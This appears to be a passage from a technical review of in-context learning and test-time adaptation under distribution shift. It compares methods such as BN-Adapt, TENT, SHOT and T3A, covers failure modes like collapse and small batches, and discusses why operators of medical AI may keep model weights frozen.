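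*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) also finds, in its analysis of a simplified transformer, that changes in the task distribution or noise level matter less as the context grows. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that pretrained transformers can adapt to the difficulty of a new task and tolerate certain differences between training and test tasks. In its experiments, errors were similar with and without a shift.

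These results concern mathematical prediction tasks, and the guarantees cover only some shifts. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) stresses that success on tasks outside the training range depends on the kind of shift. Yao and colleagues warn that changing the order or format of the same examples can change a model's answer. They recommend testing for this, and also removing the context to check whether it causes the improvement.

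### Test-time adaptation

A frozen model that uses context can sometimes recover when the data shift beyond the situations its developers anticipated. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) states, without this exception, that a frozen model can't recover from such a shift. Many deployed networks can't use context this way, but test-time adaptation changes them after release, using the unlabelled inputs they receive.

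| Method | What it changes | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | The averages and variances that normalise the network's internal values | Statistics of the current batch |
| TENT | The same statistics, plus learned scales and shifts | More confident predictions |
| SHOT | The part of the network that computes features | Confident but varied predictions, and provisional labels |
| T3A | A template for each class | Features of confidently classified inputs |

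BN-Adapt can correct simple changes. If an internal value averages 0 in training but 2 in fog, subtracting the batch's own average brings the average back to 0. TENT also minimises entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction. For two labels, entropy is 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 prediction.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested several methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. At the highest strength, the frozen network averaged 56.5% accuracy, BN-Adapt 79.6% and TENT 81.4%. Averaged over all 75 conditions, accuracy rose by 12.2 points with BN-Adapt and 13.3 with TENT, so most of the benefit came from correcting the batch-normalization statistics. Each method did worse than the frozen network in six or seven conditions, mainly those with mild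 changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus.

These corruptions rarely change the correct label, so they are roughly a case of covariate shift, where context provably cannot improve the best possible predictor. Context could still help the frozen network, which was far from the best possible predictor on noisy pictures. A better frozen network could in principle achieve the same accuracy from a single picture. The test also favoured adaptation, because every batch in the main comparison contained 200 pictures with the same corruption.

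### Smaller gains under natural shifts

*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested TENT, SHOT and T3A on recordings of brain activity from new patients, datasets and devices. Adaptation gave inconsistent gains and often reduced accuracy. TENT and SHOT, which use gradients to update weights, were the most prone to large drops in accuracy. T3A was the only method that improved accuracy on average in all three settings. Its largest average gain was 18.9 points, for one model that detected seizures.

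The best method also depends on the shift. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 11.34% from test-time adaptation. TENT did well when the new data were clean, T3A when they were very different from the training data, and SHOT when they were noisier. An operator without labels may not know which kind of shift they face.

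Large pretrained models have less to gain. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. On ten specialised image datasets, the best method raised the average accuracy of a CLIP model from 55.8% to 59.4%. For SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, the best of seven methods raised it from 73.9% to 74.1%, and the other six lowered it. On ImageNet-A, however, one method raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%. Sheng and colleagues also found that methods that raised accuracy often made the models less trustworthy on other measures, including calibration and robustness.

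### Small batches, skewed labels and collapse

Entropy minimisation can lead a network to give every input the same label with complete confidence, a failure called collapse. The network's predictions then have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so collapse minimises entropy as well as correct, confident predictions do. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet-C, the average accuracy of TENT, which minimises entropy, fell from 31.7% without context to 2.1% with 100 inputs as context.

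*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies mixed shifts, small batches and skewed labels as three common conditions in which adaptation can fail. Skewed labels cause problems for BN-Adapt because a batch of mostly cats has unusual statistics even if nothing is wrong with the pictures. Correcting those statistics removes part of the evidence for "cat". Methods that normalise each input separately are more stable, but they can also collapse. The paper finds that gradients often grow suddenly and then shrink during a collapse, which suggests that a few noisy inputs can start it.

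Results for small batches depend heavily on the method. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the proposed method reached 25.6% accuracy with batches of four but 6.5% with batches of two. With single inputs, all methods of this type scored about 0.1%. By contrast, *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 43.5% on ImageNet-R with single inputs, compared with 41.8% without adaptation.

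Newer methods limit the damage by relying less on each batch. *CAMA* (2026) shrinks unreliable batch estimates, which improved accuracy with batches of four by 7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 21 points on CIFAR-100-C. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a window of 1,024 inputs. In a test where the same 50 classes dominated throughout, the method's error was 49.2% with batches of two and 46.0% with batches of eight, and no run collapsed.

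A system can also monitor the model for collapse and reset it. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores an entry for each class and regularly reclassifies them all. A working network should give the entries many different labels, so the method resets the model if a large share receive the same one. These safeguards help in tests, but *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier theory gives no general guarantee for unlabelled data that change over time and arrive in correlated order.

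### What staying frozen costs over time

Time affects a frozen model only through changes in the data, which can be large within a year. Müller and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather with a model trained on every season except winter. Its squared error was 2.21 in familiar seasons and 6.08 in winter. Adding a batch as context reduced the winter error only to 5.7, although winter could be identified as unfamiliar from the batch every time. Rentals may be inherently harder to predict in winter, so the increase in error is not an exact measure of how much retraining would help.

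Kelly and colleagues reported that in the London mammography trial, changing an outdated threshold removed much of the excess in recalls without retraining. An operator can detect a rise in recalls from the scores, without waiting for diagnoses. But choosing a threshold that restores the old recall rate is safe only if cancer has not become more common.

A frozen network also misses later improvements. In the Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, the newer release of Transpara did better than the older one on the same examinations, so the difference reflects a better model rather than decay. Neither mammography study compares a frozen network with the same network retrained each year, so they don't show how quickly the weights become outdated.

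### Why an operator may still prefer fixed weights

A test before release measures the performance of one set of weights. If the weights then change with every batch, that result may no longer apply, and the operator may have no labels to repeat the test with. Lee and colleagues' results suggest this is a practical concern for medical data.

Adaptation also makes individual results harder to reproduce. A patient's score may depend on which patients came before, so checking a disputed score could require rerunning every input since the last reset in the original order. The operator needs only the scan and its batch to reproduce a score from a frozen model that uses context, and only the scan to reproduce one from a static rule.

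In the United States, the FDA's rules on changes to medical devices add a legal reason to keep the weights frozen. The agency generally requires a new submission for a significant change unless it has authorised a plan for that change in advance, and a new submission for every batch would be impractical. A frozen model that reads a batch probably fits this system more easily, because the reviewed software stays the same. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the model works with the batches hospitals supply, including small ones and those with an unusual mix of patients.
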